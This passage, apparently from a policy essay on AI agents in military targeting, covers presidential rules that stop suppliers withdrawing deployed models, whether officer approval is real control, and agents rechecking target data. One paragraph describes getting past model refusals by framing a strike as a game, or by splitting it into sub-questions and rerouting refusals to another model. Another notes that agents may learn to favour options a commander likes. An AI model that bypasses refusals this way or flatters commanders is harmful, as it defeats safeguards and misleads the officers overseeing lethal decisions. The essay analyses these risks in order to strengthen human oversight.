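The dispute was still going on when Trump signed NSPM-11, which made the Pentagon's position presidential policy. Under the memorandum, a supplier can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Small Wars Journal notes that officials can waive this for up to a year at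 a time. Companies can still refuse to sell a model, but they lose most of their influence over it once the armed forces are using it.

Limits trained into a model are harder to remove by contract, but a team of agents could weaken them by accident. Models that refused a direct question about a nuclear strike answered it when it was framed as a move in a game. A coordinating agent also changes the framing when it splits a strike into separate questions about fuel, routes and roof thickness. Each agent might refuse the whole task but answer its own question. If one refuses, the coordinating agent may treat the refusal as a technical fault and send the question to another model.

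### When approval is control

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their concern, since commanders reportedly approved a target that nobody had checked against current images.

Requiring an officer's approval gives humans control only if the officer would reject a bad option. To do that, the officer needs time, information that didn't come from the agents, and the freedom to say no. In Gaza, where superiors reportedly shouted for more targets, an officer who rejected many would have had to explain the shortfall.

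If an officer approves 995 of 1,000 options, the agents may be excellent or the officer may have stopped reading. A headquarters could test whether the officer is reading by planting options with known errors during exercises, such as one that closes the harbour in the example. It would need to plant many, because an officer who rejects all of 20 planted options could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors, at the 95% confidence level. If the officer rejects all of 300, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

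The results would also show how fast the agents should work. If officers catch nearly all planted errors at ten options an hour but only half at 60, the headquarters can limit the agents to ten. This would sacrifice some of the speed the Pentagon is buying them for. That may be unacceptable in a missile attack, but the delay usually matters little for fixed sites.

### Could and should in Britain

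In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with the law, and a policy adviser considers whether the force should carry it out. Summers gives the example of a strike on a senior enemy commander in a crowded district, which may be lawful but still enrage a neighbouring country or divide a coalition. The policy question is harder to give to an agent because no fixed rule answers it. An agent that reports "lawful, 40 minutes" may also make a pause to consider the policy question look like delay.

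Summers thinks Western forces can't keep their present form of human oversight when operations run at machine speed, and should redesign it rather than abandon it. Summers also thinks allied governments should agree now on which judgments stay with people, and use AI to improve oversight.

Agreement may be difficult because official standards differ. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, and Britain's wider doctrine uses that phrase too. A staff could reasonably claim to oversee a process even if it had no time to stop it, though it would be hard to describe that as control.

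*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises Britain's plans over human control, the danger to civilians and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. The last criticism is the most practical, because without those records the ministry would have no baseline for judging the software.

### What agents could check

Agents could be very useful for planning work other than targeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle in which staffs plan the next day's air sorties. It concluded that decision-support software could make both faster and more flexible with fewer people, while keeping human judgment. Mistakes in resupply can still lead to deaths, but staff can often correct them before anyone fires. The Belfer Center at Harvard published a broader argument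 that planning agents could compare constraints across many data sets and might reduce groupthink and the wish to please a superior. Whether they reduce that wish depends on how they are set up, because an agent that learns which options a commander approves could end up favouring options the commander likes.

The strongest case is checking old target data. Software that scans intelligence systems all day to find new targets could also reopen every existing target file, look for newer images and compare the label with other databases. People rarely have time for this. Take the earlier example of 13,000 targets, 2% of them wrong, and suppose that agents detect 90% of the errors but also raise a false alarm on 5% of the correct entries:

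| | Targets | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 260 | 234 |
| Correct entries | 12,740 | 637 |
| Total | 13,000 | 871 |

Only about one flag in four would mark a real error, which analysts might find tiresome. But at an hour per target, they would need 871 hours to check the flagged targets, compared with 13,000 for the whole list. If they judged every flag correctly, the number of wrong targets would fall from 260 to 26.

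The check works best if the agent describes the building from new images before it is given the official label, so that the label can't influence the description. The agent should use a different model from the one that proposed the target, since two copies of the same model are likely to make some of the same mistakes. It should be able to put a target on hold but never to clear one, because clearing a target by mistake could lead to a strike on a school, whereas a mistaken hold causes an hour's delay.

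Someone also has to give the agent access to the right systems. An agent that could read only the official target database would have found nothing wrong in Minab, because the analyst's note was in a separate tool.
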